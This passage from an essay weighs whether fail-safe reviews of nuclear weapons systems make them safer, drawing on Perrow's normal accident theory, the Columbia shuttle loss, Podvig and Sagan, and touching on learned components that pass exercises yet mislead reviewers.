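Most fail-safe measures belong in Perrow's "tolerate and improve" category, because they make a system safer without changing what it is for. Reviewers could go further and recommend ending launch on warning, the kind of redesign he called for in his later work. But he put nuclear weapons among the systems to abandon, so he would not have accepted regular reviews as enough.

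Normal accident theory gives several reasons for caution. Reviewers may miss combinations of failures nobody has imagined, and any safeguard they add may create new combinations. They also could not resolve the conflict between central control and local judgment while deadlines stayed short.

Reviewers may also trust past success too much. In his review of Perrow's book, Piccard cites the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulation struck it. Managers had judged the risk small because insulation had hit earlier shuttles without destroying them, but a handful of safe flights could show only that the chance of disaster was probably below about one in five. A learned component that had passed every exercise could mislead reviewers in the same way, because no exercise reproduces a real attack.

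Reviews can still be useful despite these objections. The analysts who examined American missile defense in 2005 found dangerous interactions between working parts before any accident, and a fail-safe review could use the same methods. Reviews also cost little compared with a new arsenal or a new war. But the physicist Pavel Podvig, whom Borrie quotes, doubts whether the institutions that set nuclear policy can build a safe arsenal, even if one is imaginable. A review whose findings go in secret to the organization that runs the weapons does little to address that doubt.

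Sagan favored sharing safety technology with new nuclear states, as long as it didn't make their forces readier to fire. But he warned that such help could backfire if it led them to believe they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. A fail-safe review could backfire in the same way in any country if the government took a favorable report on its software as permission to shorten the time for a decision.
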